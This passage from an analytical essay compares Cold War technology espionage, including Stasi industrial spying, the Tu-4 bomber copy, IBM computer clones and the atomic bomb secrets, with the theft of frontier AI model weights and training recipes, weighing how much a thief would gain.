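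In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. Without espionage, the ratio would have been about 3.1 according to the 2017 paper, making East Germany's relative productivity about 6% lower. The version published in 2020 raises that figure to 13.3%. Electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, gained more. West German electronics was 5.2 times as productive in 1989 and would have been 6.6 times as productive without espionage, according to the 2017 paper. But the ratio had been only 4.8 in 1972, so East Germany fell further behind despite its spying.

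Most of the benefit came from a small share of the information. The Stasi graded many of the items, and the 2.8% it called "very valuable" had by far the largest effect. Sectors already close to the West German level also benefited much more. The estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

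Espionage also displaced research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents in East Germany, but not in West Germany. Meyersson said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that espionage is "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, considered the programme a failure in the end. One of her examples is a one-megabit memory chip. The company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, and informants delivered several batches in 1988. East Germany showed off a prototype that year but never managed to mass-produce the chip.

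More recent evidence also suggests that thieves gain less than they might hope. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American companies, most of them for China's benefit. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, but not when the spies failed to obtain anything. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60% over a decade, but Chinese exports in those industries showed no net gain. This is puzzling, because a thief who can't use a technology shouldn't do its owner so much harm. Some of those industries may have been in trouble for other reasons, and export figures exclude what Chinese companies sold at home.

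### Which case fits running a stolen model

A thief who only wants to run a stolen model is in a much better position than any of the Cold War copiers. Tupolev needed hundreds of factories to build 847 bombers based on three originals, whereas a weights file can be copied exactly without a factory. The thief can benefit from the developer's skill without reproducing it, so Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity hardly applies.

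The closest precedent for stolen weights is the software that ran on IBM's computers. Copying it was easy, and the Soviet bloc could use it as soon as it had compatible machines, which took years to build. A thief also needs the right machines, but most buyers can order suitable chips.

For a country that can't buy enough chips, the atomic bomb is a better comparison. Fuchs's information reached Moscow four years before the first Soviet test, but the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium, and more detail about the design could not have replaced it. Similarly, a stolen model could be of little use on a national scale until the thief had enough chips. The comparison is imperfect because a thief with only a few servers can still run one copy of a model, whereas a country with half the necessary plutonium can't build a bomb.

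The largest difference is how quickly the original goes out of date. The US Air Force flew B-29s until 1960, so the Tu-4, a copy that arrived five years late, still gave the Soviet Union a long-range bomber that could carry an atomic bomb. IBM announced a successor to the System/360 after six years. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its frontier model in less than three months. A model that took as long to copy as the Tu-4 would be many generations old, but a thief can have a stolen model in full use within a couple of months.

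### Which case fits building the next one

Of the four cases, the IBM copies come closest to the theft of weights by a laboratory that wants to build better models, though none matches it. The Soviet bloc's computers could run IBM's programs, but they did not help their makers get ahead of IBM. A laboratory that relies on stolen models would likewise have to wait for the owner's next model and steal that too.

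Better designs followed the Tu-4 and the K-13, probably because the copies were hard to make. Soviet engineers had to work out how to make every part, and they kept those skills for later designs. A thief learns nothing by copying a file, and writing the software to run and fine-tune the model teaches some engineering but not how to pretrain a model. Engineers who take an engine apart can also identify its alloys, measure its parts and often find marks left by the tools. Weights carry few such traces of the training process, so a stolen model reveals less about how it was made than a captured missile does.

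The atomic bomb secrets stolen by the Soviet Union are a closer match for a stolen recipe. The information was compact, and it was valuable because the Soviet Union already had good physicists and was willing to pay for the industry. It saved time on the first bomb, but later Soviet designs owed much less to it. The results from East Germany were similar, with a few important secrets producing most of the benefit, mainly in sectors that were nearly as advanced as their rivals. A strong laboratory with plenty of chips would therefore probably gain most from a stolen recipe.

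Frontier models are also easier to imitate than stealth fighters. The quick rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot is more like Germany's experience with the Dreadnought than China's with the F-22. Like the German shipbuilders, the two companies could use general resources, which for them included commercial chips and published methods. They could also test ideas in days or weeks, whereas an aircraft designer may wait years. Mistakes matter less too, because slightly worse training data usually makes a model only slightly worse, while a badly cast turbine blade can destroy an engine.

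Theft might displace a laboratory's own research, as it did in East Germany, but this is hard to predict. Managers might see little point in an expensive training run that was likely to produce a worse model than the stolen one. The laboratory's engineers would then get less practice, and the laboratory would struggle if the thefts stopped. But East Germany was a planned economy cut off from much foreign technology, and an AI company with competitors at home has stronger reasons to keep training its own models.

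The Cold War copiers also had few legal alternatives. The Soviet Union asked the United States for B-29s during World War II and did not get them, and Western export controls later kept it from buying the best computers. A laboratory today can download a good open-weight model instead of stealing one.
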